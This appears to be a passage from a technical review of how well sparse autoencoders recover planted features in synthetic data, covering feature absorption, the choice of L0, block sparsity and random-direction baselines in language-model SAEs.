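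The budget $s$ applies to one feature, while an SAE's sparsity setting applies to the whole activation. Four active latents would be plenty for one circle, but if four circles are present, the SAE has only one latent for each. Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of tightening this shared limit, using TopK SAEs on planted subspaces and counting the latents that made up 90% of the SAE's contributions to a feature. When they cut the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count rose from about 32 to about 647 for 16-dimensional features but stayed near 8 for four-dimensional ones. Reconstruction also got worse, so some of the extra latents may reflect a poor fit rather than an efficient covering.

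A generous budget doesn't remove the problem if the loss penalises the sum of the latent values. Take a circle of radius 1 and two perpendicular latents that span its plane, with values of either sign. A point at 45 degrees needs a value of 0.71 on each, a total of 1.41. A third latent pointing straight at it would need a value of only 1. Averaged over the circle, the total is 1.27 with two latents and approaches 1 as latents are added in every direction. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a moderate penalty, any additional direction in the plane lowers the best achievable loss, although two latents already span it. They also show that a spare latent that duplicates one of the two can lower the loss by rotating away from it. (A similar saving rewards absorption when one feature implies another.)

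Any third latent in the plane raises the coherence to at least 0.5, above the subspace-recovery theorem's limit of 1/3. The loss therefore favors dictionaries for which the theorem doesn't guarantee capture. The result about the loss covers only this penalty, however, and assumes the best possible code for every input. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that it doesn't show that TopK training must fragment a feature.

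### Why block sparsity matches a sum of manifolds

A different penalty would remove the reward for splitting. *Structuring Sparsity* derives one from assumptions about how the activations arise. They follow the generator described earlier, with a $b$-dimensional subspace for each feature and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. Each feature is absent with probability $1-p$. If it is present, its coordinates are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball $B_R$ of radius $R$. With the subspaces $V_i$ known, the most probable set of coordinates minimises

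$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_i z_i V_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of blocks with } z_i \ne 0), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\Bigl(\frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\Bigr) .$$

The squared error term comes from the noise. The other term adds a fixed penalty for each feature that is switched on, regardless of its position in the ball, because every position is equally likely. For two-dimensional features that are present one time in twelve, with $R = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.035. If the subspaces don't overlap, switching a block on lowers the sum of the two terms when the block's contribution is longer than about 0.27.

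The block penalty stays the same however one rotates the axes within the subspace. A penalty that counts individual latents depends on the axes. It is one for a point along one of two perpendicular latents and two for a point between them, even though both points are equally typical of a circle.

"Matched" has a limited meaning here. The assumed distribution fills the whole ball, while a planted circle occupies only the edge of a disk, so the penalty suits the circle's plane but doesn't favor a circle over a disk. The value of $\lambda$ depends on the coordinate units because it depends on the volume, but the form of the penalty doesn't. Most importantly, the derivation takes the subspaces as given. Even with the subspaces known, finding the best set of blocks is computationally intractable in general, so practical BSFs approximate it. In the synthetic tests of *Structuring Sparsity*, BSFs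 recovered the planted shapes much better than a TopK SAE did.

Dalili and Mahdavi consider one feature at a time and prove that every solution with the lowest possible loss sends almost all of the feature's points to a single learned block that spans the feature's subspace. The proof assumes that the points are spread evenly over a sphere in that subspace, the blocks are large enough, only one block may be active, and the penalty on each block's size is moderate. They leave the extension to sums of features open.

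When the blocks are known, the coherence condition for sums has the same form as before, except that $k$ counts active blocks and $\mu$ is the largest cosine between directions in different blocks. Four active shapes would require $\mu < 1/7$. The 48 randomly oriented shapes of Bhalla and colleagues are far from meeting this condition. If we took just one random direction from each shape, about 120 of the 1,128 pairs would have a cosine above 1/7, and the condition is stricter still because it applies to the closest directions in each pair of shapes.

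### The geometry each activation function assumes

The encoder's non-linearity also limits what an SAE can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses this limit using each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent fires. In a ReLU SAE, a latent fires when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single latent can therefore match a feature exactly only if a flat boundary separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. The same holds for JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. In a TopK SAE, a latent's pre-activation must also be among the $k$ largest, so its receptive field is a union of pyramid-like regions. This suits features that differ in angle, but the fixed number of active latents suits only features that all have the same dimension.

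They tested the first prediction with clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for one feature. A straight line could separate a cluster from the rest if it was far from zero, but not if it was near zero. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected a separable cluster perfectly (an F1 of 1), but their F1 never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents did moderately on both. To test the second prediction, they placed five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension. The smallest cluster required eight active latents. The other designs used more latents for larger clusters and explained at least 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

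Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE around the properties they had identified. Their SpaDE gives each latent a reference point, activates the latent according to how close the input is to that point, and makes the latent values sum to 1. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. This supports their argument that the encoder should suit the geometry, but they chose a test with exactly the properties they had designed SpaDE to handle. Each input also belonged to only one cluster, so the test involved no superposition.

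SpaDE did best on separate clusters, but its assumption makes it poorly suited to superposition, where activations are sums of features. Bhalla and colleagues prove that reference points which cover sums of manifolds can't lie close to the separate manifolds. If two circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes are always active together, every activation is at least 1 away from both circles, and so is every reference point that sits on the data. Each reference point then represents a combination of two angles. Covering each circle at 12 positions would take 144 reference points for two circles and 20,736 for four.

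### What the theorems leave to training

Most of these results either start from a given dictionary or describe the global minimum of an idealised loss, so they don't establish that training will reach either one. Shi and colleagues add that recovery guarantees have to be checked separately for each distribution of features and each method of finding the codes. One theorem they discuss assumes that the number of latents equals the number of dimensions, which rules out superposition.

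Nelson and colleagues study a setting closer to training, in which two SAEs have each learned their own dictionary. They start from a standard condition called restricted isometry, which requires $Dz$ to have nearly the same length as $z$ for every sparse code $z$. With 4,096 latents and 40 active, verifying it would mean checking about $10^{96}$ combinations. They therefore require it only for the combinations formed by pooling the active latents of two data samples. If both SAEs satisfy this weaker condition, reconstruct almost every input well, and have sufficiently varied combinations of active latents, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

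That theorem still assumes good reconstruction, which training may not achieve. On the noiseless planted data, the mean squared error was 0.447 for the TopK SAE and 0.001 for the five-step design. Agreement between runs is also a weaker result than recovery, since two SAEs could agree on the wrong directions. A better encoder doesn't guarantee agreement. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the five-step design had the lowest reconstruction error, but its active latents overlapped less between runs (0.38) than those of the simpler design that also allowed negative values (0.63). Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation causes the remaining difficulty.

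Whether an SAE recovers planted directions can also depend on its design. Korznikov and colleagues gave their TopK and BatchTopK SAEs the same data, number of latents and L0, but only the TopK SAE found the planted directions. A guarantee based on those three factors alone would apply equally to both SAEs, so it could not account for this difference.

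## Synthetic data with planted directions

The simplest planted test uses features that are single directions. SAEs assume features of this kind, so the test favours them, and the first results were encouraging.

### The result that encouraged researchers to use SAEs

In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, published an interim report called *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. They planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with some features firing more often than others and some tending to fire together. They then trained an SAE with the L1 penalty described earlier, which penalizes the sum of latent values. They had thought the SAE might reconstruct the activations well using the wrong directions.

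The SAE recovered nearly all of the planted features. Any penalty strength from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked, and recovery stayed almost complete with up to eight times as many latents as planted features. If the penalty was too weak, an SAE could reconstruct the activations well but recover the features badly, so the team warned against judging recovery by reconstruction error. They also tried SAEs on a small language model, but the signs that had accompanied good recovery on the synthetic data looked different there, and they couldn't tell whether they had found the model's features.

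Two research groups took up the method in 2023. One, at Anthropic, published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported interpretable latents in a small language model.

### Thirty-two features per dimension

Korznikov and colleagues argued that two features per dimension makes the problem too easy, since SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They therefore planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each of four SAE designs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. Two of the designs, TopK and JumpReLU, were described earlier. The third, BatchTopK, applies TopK's limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs get more than 20 latents and others fewer. The fourth, Matryoshka, trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. This pushes common, general features into the smallest group.

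When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered nearly all of them and BatchTopK recovered only 3. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly as BatchTopK, with a similar explained variance of about 67%. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka recovered 0.03% of the features, which is a single direction.

An explained variance of 67% sounds respectable, but random latents do nearly as well on this data. Take 3,200 random latents that have nothing to do with the planted features, and let the 20 best aligned with each activation fire in proportion to their alignment. By the cosine density given earlier, these 20 have an average squared cosine of 0.078 with the activation, or $s = 1.57$ in total. The parts that point along the activation add up, while the perpendicular parts partly cancel. With the best overall scale, the share of variance explained is about

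$$\frac{s}{s + 0.92} \approx 0.63 ,$$

where 0.92 is roughly the perpendicular share of each chosen latent's squared length. So the three trained SAEs beat random latents by about four percentage points.

When firing rates varied, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all among the most frequent. These percentages count every feature equally, although the firing rates differ by a factor of about 20,000. About 58% of the planted features fire on fewer than one input in a thousand. Together they produce less than 2% of all firings, so learning them would reduce an SAE's reconstruction loss very little. If TopK recovered exactly the most frequent 43%, those features account for almost 99% of firings. The most frequent 8% account for a little over half.

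Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they didn't test this. The limit doesn't match the data especially well, since exactly 20 features are active on only about 9% of inputs. BatchTopK can vary this number, so it looks better suited to the data, but it failed.

### Whether the task was too hard

Twenty active features is a lot for 100 dimensions, and the failures would mean little if no method could have done better. Whether a method could have done better depends on what it has to recover.

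Each activation contains enough information to identify its active features. Any 100 of the random directions are linearly independent, so two different codes with at most 50 active features each can't produce the same activation. The generator adds no noise, so the true code, which has 20 active features, is the only code that sparse that reproduces the activation exactly.

Finding that code is much harder. A standard formula for random dictionaries is more precise than the compressed-sensing condition in the theory section, which left a constant unspecified. For non-negative codes, minimising the sum of the latent values usually finds the right code with up to about 16 active features in data of this size. The samples here average 20 active features, and only about 22% have 16 or fewer.

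An SAE's one-pass encoder does worse still, even if it already has the planted directions and only has to measure how well the activation aligns with each. An active feature contributes about 1 to its own measurement, while interference from the others has a standard deviation of about 0.48. With 3,180 inactive features, interference alone produces many of the largest measurements. Only about 7 of the top 20 belong to active features, for an F1 of about 0.34. The planted directions cover the space almost evenly, so no other linear readout would do much better.

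The objection is therefore strong for detecting which features are active on a given input, but weak for learning the directions, because TopK learned nearly all of them when firing rates were equal. An SAE can learn directions from many samples, so errors on individual samples can average out. Nobody has shown how much recovery is possible when firing rates vary, so 43% could be close to the limit or far below it.

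### A larger and more realistic generator

*SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so its directions overlap less. It also adds properties that researchers expect in language models. The features' base firing rates fall from 40% to 0.05% along a Zipfian curve, with the $i$-th most common feature firing at a rate roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{i}$. The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, and a feature can fire only when its parent does. At most one child of each parent fires at a time, and it fires more strongly when the parent does. Weak random correlations also link the features. On average, 34 features are active at a time.

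The benchmark compares five designs, each trained with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs generally had the best directions (by MCC) and were the best detectors (by F1), although they reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.

The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. Only the probes had labels, so the comparison is unequal, but it shows that a simple readout can detect these features very well. The objection about task difficulty is much weaker here than for the 100-dimensional data.

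Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. In their results, "match" is the average best cosine between planted and learned directions.

| SAE design | Explained variance, $k=20$ | Match, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | Match, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
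| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka comes last here and first in the benchmark's own experiments. (The 0.83 average is presumably over the latents, since an SAE with far fewer latents than features could not average that much over all the planted directions.) The scoring differs, because the benchmark matches latents to features one-to-one, but the training probably matters too. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic data. In the benchmark's experiments, JumpReLU was tuned for this data and Matryoshka was given an extra loss that revives latents which have stopped firing. Each ranking therefore compares the designs as one group trained them, and neither shows that one design is better in general.

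### A better encoder that learned worse features

The benchmark also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to fit the part of the activation that earlier choices left unexplained, much like the idealised decoder in the theory section. That decoder's advantage over a one-pass encoder assumed a suitable dictionary, but a Matching Pursuit SAE has to learn its dictionary while using this procedure.

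Matching Pursuit explained more variance than any other design, but its MCC and F1 were poor. To find out why, *SynthSAEBench* varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit explained more variance even though its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less.

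In this test, better reconstruction accompanied a worse dictionary. The paper concludes that the encoder was fitting superposition noise, the interference caused by overlapping features. In a crowded space, some latent will nearly always align with what remains of the activation, whichever features produced it. An encoder that can keep searching for such latents can therefore lower the error without learning the planted directions. A simple linear encoder is less able to do this, which the paper suggests may be one reason more elaborate encoders have struggled to beat it.

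### What happens when L0 is wrong

Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance in most of the benchmark's SAEs while slightly lowering F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also created the benchmark, had already studied this effect in a much easier setting in *Sparse but Wrong* (2026). They planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition. The features fired in correlated patterns, and about 11 were active on average. BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents learned every feature when L0 was 11.

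At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. A latent included positive amounts of features that tended to fire with its own feature and negative amounts of features that tended not to. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

The researchers then built an SAE from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5 as well. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. The correct dictionary would therefore rank below the incorrect one on a plot of reconstruction error against L0, which researchers commonly use to compare SAE designs.

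A small example shows why mixing pays. Take two perpendicular features of size 1, each active alone on 20% of inputs and both active together on another 20%. Allow only one latent to fire per input. With the correct dictionary, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.2. Now tilt the first latent by an angle $\theta$ towards the second feature and leave the second latent alone. The average error becomes

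$$0.2\,\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta) .$$

The first term comes from inputs with only the first feature, which the tilted latent reconstructs less well. The second comes from inputs with both features, which it reconstructs better. For a small tilt, the added error grows with $\theta^2$ and the reduction grows with $2\theta$, so any small tilt lowers the overall error. At the best angle, about 32 degrees, the error is 0.076.

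Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it. They also observed this in an experiment with five features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8, and the latents drifted into mixtures of the features.

Correcting L0 later in training doesn't always correct the latents. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training led the SAE to learn the correct features, but when L0 was raised from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, mixing was least severe near an L0 of 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features, but some remained because the SAE was too narrow. The SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* have one latent for every four features, so their narrowness also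 encourages mixing at any L0.

The true L0 is unknown for a real network, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measure the average absolute cosine between all pairs of latents. They reason that latents which mix the same features will overlap. In their synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On two small language models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that point did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low. But the curve for one of the models was nearly flat over a wide range, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

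### Random directions in language-model SAEs

Researchers usually judge an SAE for a language model by its scores on several standard tests, because they can't count the features it has recovered. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether these scores would fall if parts of the SAE were random. They trained three restricted versions of the SAE on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. A frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold for firing. A soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

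These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the single best latent's accuracy at detecting a concept such as sentiment, and guessing scores 0.50. The causal editing test swaps latent values between two inputs to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris. In a separate interpretability test, one language model described each latent and another used the description to predict where the latent fires. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above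 0.7.

The frozen decoder's probing score is the most striking, because training never changed its directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew these directions at random from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they reflected where the data vary most. But a frozen decoder with uniformly random directions still scored 0.67. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

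The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs goes further than its results. No single baseline was close on everything. The frozen decoder was closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder was closest on editing. Across both models, with three training runs for each SAE, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Shi and colleagues add that SAEs with frozen random directions do worse at controlling a specific behaviour with a few latents.

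The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature direction that training favours. The best of 73,728 random latents would typically reach only about 0.09 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature is extremely unlikely to lie within the permitted range of any latent. This rules out exact alignment, but a latent could still learn a substantial part of a feature. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

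Some scores barely differ between the SAEs. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, causal editing scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.51, whether or not the SAE had random parts.

The frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the generator was simple. The inference is weak, because the same experiments show that these scores change little whether or not an SAE has learned its directions. So a TopK SAE could recover more of a language model's features than its rivals without scoring much higher.

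### What the generators assume

*SynthSAEBench* presents its benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real network. This argument holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other ways, and it might be harder if its features are more crowded. For random directions, the typical overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour scales roughly as $\sqrt{\ln N / d}$ for $N$ features in $d$ dimensions, so adding dimensions reduces it much faster than adding features raises it. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that the benchmark's overlap of about 0.15 is similar to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Even ten trillion features would have an average nearest-neighbour overlap below 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions.

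The 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.36. If a language model's features are spread out like random directions, they overlap much less, and an SAE that fails on the 100-dimensional data might still recover them. That failure is good evidence that explained variance can't establish that an SAE has recovered the true directions, but weaker evidence about how much SAEs recover from language models.

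Assuming that features are directions also limits the scores, since cosine matching doesn't work for a circle. *SynthSAEBench* notes that SAEs are difficult to evaluate on curved features and leaves these features to future work.

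## Synthetic data with planted hierarchies

Many features are special cases of more general ones. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so an input with the comma feature always has the punctuation feature too. To plant such a hierarchy, an experimenter lets the specific feature (the child) fire only when the general one (the parent) fires, while the parent can also fire without the child. The trees in *SynthSAEBench* follow this rule, but its features also overlap and correlate in other ways, so the effect of the hierarchy itself is hard to measure there, whereas smaller experiments isolate it.

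### Four features and one dependency

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) planted four perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always with a strength of 1. The team trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Each feature had its own latent, which pointed in the feature's direction and fired on the same inputs.

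They then made feature 1 fire only on inputs where feature 0 also fired, while keeping its overall rate at 5% of inputs. The latent for the parent (feature 0) kept its direction but stopped firing whenever the child (feature 1) was present. The child's latent still fired on the right inputs, but its direction became the sum of the parent and child feature directions. The two independent features were unaffected.

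This is the simplest form of absorption. The data had no superposition or noise, and the SAE had a latent for every feature, so only the dependency can explain the change.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the directions of the parent and the child. When both are present, the activation is $f_0 + f_1$. An SAE with the correct directions needs two latents with a value of 1 each, so its L1 cost is 2. A single latent along the sum has the direction $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and reconstructs the same activation with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. These are the costs for the parent and child in the four-feature data:

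| | Coded separately | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cost, parent alone (20% of inputs) | 1 | 1 |
| L1 cost, parent and child (5% of inputs) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average L1 cost | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption can also happen gradually. Suppose the child's latent takes on a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent fires with a value of only $1 - \delta$ when the child is present. The reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If all directions have length 1, the L1 cost of an input with both features is

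$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2} ,$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. The correct solution is therefore not even a local minimum. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, because the reconstruction error is zero all along the path and any positive penalty favours moving along it. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the absorbing direction can grow longer than 1, so that the cost falls all the way to 1.

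### What a researcher would see

The scores described earlier reflect different parts of the damage. Explained variance is 100%. One latent matches the parent's direction perfectly, but the child's best cosine is only 0.71, so at a threshold of 0.8 the SAE has recovered three of the four features. The MCC is 0.93. F1 is perfect for the child's latent but 0.89 for the parent's, which misses every input with the child and so has a recall of 0.8.

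The tree also looks wrong. A natural way to find parents and children among latents is to check whether one fires only when the other does. After absorption, the parent and child latents never fire together, so they fail this test. Their directions have a cosine of 0.71, although the planted directions were perpendicular. A researcher could easily mistake them for two related but mutually exclusive features, such as two breeds of dog.

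With more children, the parent's latent has more exceptions. If every occurrence of the parent comes with some child, and each child's latent absorbs the parent, the parent's latent never fires. The SAE has then split the general feature into specific ones, and a researcher reading its latents would find one each for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. A probe could still recover the general feature by combining the children's latents.

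### Partial absorption and hard limits on L0

Real features probably vary in how strongly they fire. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the SAE absorbed the parent feature only partly. On an input where both features had a strength of 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 and the child's at 1.27. These values fit the formula above with $\delta = 0.78$. The parent's latent supplies a small correction because the child's latent can't adjust the strengths of parent and child separately. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent did not fire.

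The dependency doesn't have to be strict either. In another run, 5% of the child's firings occurred without the parent. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 when the child was present and at 1 when it was not. A score based only on whether a latent fires would not detect this distortion.

BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so Chanin and colleagues tested one on 12 perpendicular features, including one parent and one child, with a limit of two active latents per input on average. It also absorbed the parent. However, the planted features had an average L0 of 2.14, so correct latents would have exceeded the limit, while absorption lowers the average to 1.90. The absorption may therefore be another result of setting L0 too low. With a limit above 2.14, correct latents would reconstruct everything and absorption would bring no gain. On a real network, reconstruction is never perfect at a useful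 L0, so the limit nearly always matters.

### When a parent latent replaces its children

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" to mean nearly the reverse, in which one latent for the parent replaces the latents for its children. They ask when this becomes the more efficient way to represent a family.

In their generator, child $i$ has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent direction, which all the children share, and $r_i$ is that child's own part, perpendicular to $v$ and to the other children's parts. $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. When $k$ children are active, the activation is $kv$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of their $r_i$.

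Suppose each active latent costs $\lambda$, whatever its value. Coding every child separately costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ but loses the children's own parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1} .$$

For $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, this boundary is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. With one active child, using the parent latent never gives a lower loss.

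The formula compares only two ways of coding the family. A larger dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of children can beat both, because each activation then incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ and no error. For four children, this takes only 15 latents. Zhang and colleagues also consider mixing one parent latent with some latents for the children's own parts, and show that this never beats both pure strategies at the same $\lambda$.

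Their main result is that the boundary held to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings they tried. They computed the two costs on random samples, without a trained SAE, and recorded the $\lambda$ at which the parent latent had the lower cost on at least half of the samples with two or more active children. Since the formula comes from the same two costs, the check mainly shows that one typical value of $k$ can stand in for a varying one.

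The test with trained TopK SAEs is more informative. It covered four family sizes and four values of $\alpha^2$, with the number of active latents in place of $\lambda$. The SAEs switched strategies within one step of the prediction in 12 of the 16 settings. The prediction failed in the four settings with 16 children, the largest family size, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

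A further sweep of 507 runs varied how often siblings fired and how correlated they were, and included families of 32 and 64. Zhang and colleagues report that the boundary predicted where absorption occurred throughout the sweep, but they give no agreement rate. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the failures at 16 children.

They also looked for signs of the boundary in public SAEs for Pythia-160M, where nobody planted the hierarchy. They took families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word relations, and measured how much better the SAE's directions matched a family's parent than its children. This gap should be smaller for families with a higher predicted boundary. On families set aside for a final test, the rank correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. As a control, they replaced each family's children with children from other families, and none of 500 shuffles gave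 an equally strong correlation.

The shuffles control well for family size and arbitrary grouping, but not for word frequency or similar spelling. The link to the theory is weaker. Zhang and colleagues developed the new measure after the one they had committed to in advance failed, with a correlation of +0.41 when −0.6 or below was required. They also used family size as a stand-in for $k$ and then controlled for family size in the correlations. This removes most of the formula's dependence on $k$, so the correlations mainly test whether families with more varied children have a smaller gap.

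### Making early latents work without later ones

The loss calculation suggests that penalising a parent latent for staying inactive could prevent the original kind of absorption, where a child takes over its parent's direction. The nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE effectively impose this penalty.

When an input contains both the parent and the child, and the parent's latent comes first in the order, a reconstruction that can use only this latent has a squared error of 1 if the latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on this input. It reduces the penalty by only 0.59 times the penalty strength, which was 0.00003 in the four-feature toy, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

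In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested this on a planted tree in 20 dimensions by training an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each. In the ordinary SAE, the parents' latents stopped firing when their children fired, and the latents' directions mixed parents with children. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents' latents kept firing, and each latent matched one planted feature. This match appeared as a clear diagonal in a heatmap of the cosines between learned and planted directions, with only small overlaps elsewhere.

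The heatmap is good evidence that the nested loss prevents absorption in this tree, but Bussmann and colleagues give no recovery percentage. Their list of parts specific to the Matryoshka SAE also includes an adjustment that steered L0 to its true value, about 1.23. If the ordinary SAE was trained without this adjustment, its L0 could account for some of the difference between the two.

The nested loss may also cause milder mixing. The first few latents form a very narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs mix correlated features, as the experiment with 25 latents for 50 features showed. If a single latent had to reconstruct both the parent and child in the four-feature data, its best direction would tilt about 13 degrees from the parent towards the child. The reconstructions that use more latents counteract this tilt but may not remove it entirely, which might explain the small overlaps in the heatmap.

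The protection also depends on where the groups end. In the toy model, Bussmann and colleagues drew the group sizes at random during training, so a boundary could fall between any parent and child. For Gemma-2-2B they used five fixed groups, the smallest with 2,048 latents. If a parent and its child both land in that smallest group, the loss never includes a reconstruction that uses the parent's latent without the child's.

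Absorption still fell sharply on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The test measures how often the latent for a word's first letter fails to fire and a more specific latent takes over its role. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Reducing absorption should lower explained variance somewhat, because absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of latents.

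### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, designed Matching Pursuit SAEs for trees with a geometry they call conditional orthogonality. Directions from different levels are perpendicular, but directions within a level may overlap. For example, "animal" would be perpendicular to "dog", while "dog" and "cat" could have a positive cosine.

After the SAE subtracts a chosen latent's contribution, the remainder is perpendicular to that latent, so the next choice tends to come from a different level of the hierarchy. The procedure guarantees that the remainder is perpendicular only to the most recent latent, though Costa and colleagues observed that it was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones too.

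Costa and colleagues tested several SAE designs on a planted tree and varied how much the features within a level overlapped. One score measured how far the cosines within a level departed from the planted ones, and another measured unwanted overlap between levels. The second score would detect absorption, which turns a planted cosine of 0 into 0.71. They report that only the Matching Pursuit SAE preserved the structure both within and between levels, and that Matryoshka SAEs did not. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other toy test, where 20 dimensions left room for every feature to be perpendicular to the others. When siblings overlap, a one-pass encoder also has to correct for interference between them, and the Matryoshka SAE's nested loss doesn't help with that.

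However, choosing latents in sequence does not by itself prevent absorption. If the dictionary already contains the absorbed latent along $f_0 + f_1$, its alignment with an input containing both features is 1.41, while the parent latent's is 1. The SAE therefore picks the absorbed latent, which leaves no residual. If training minimises only reconstruction error, the correct and absorbed dictionaries have equal error when the SAE can take two steps, but the absorbed dictionary has lower error when it can take only one.

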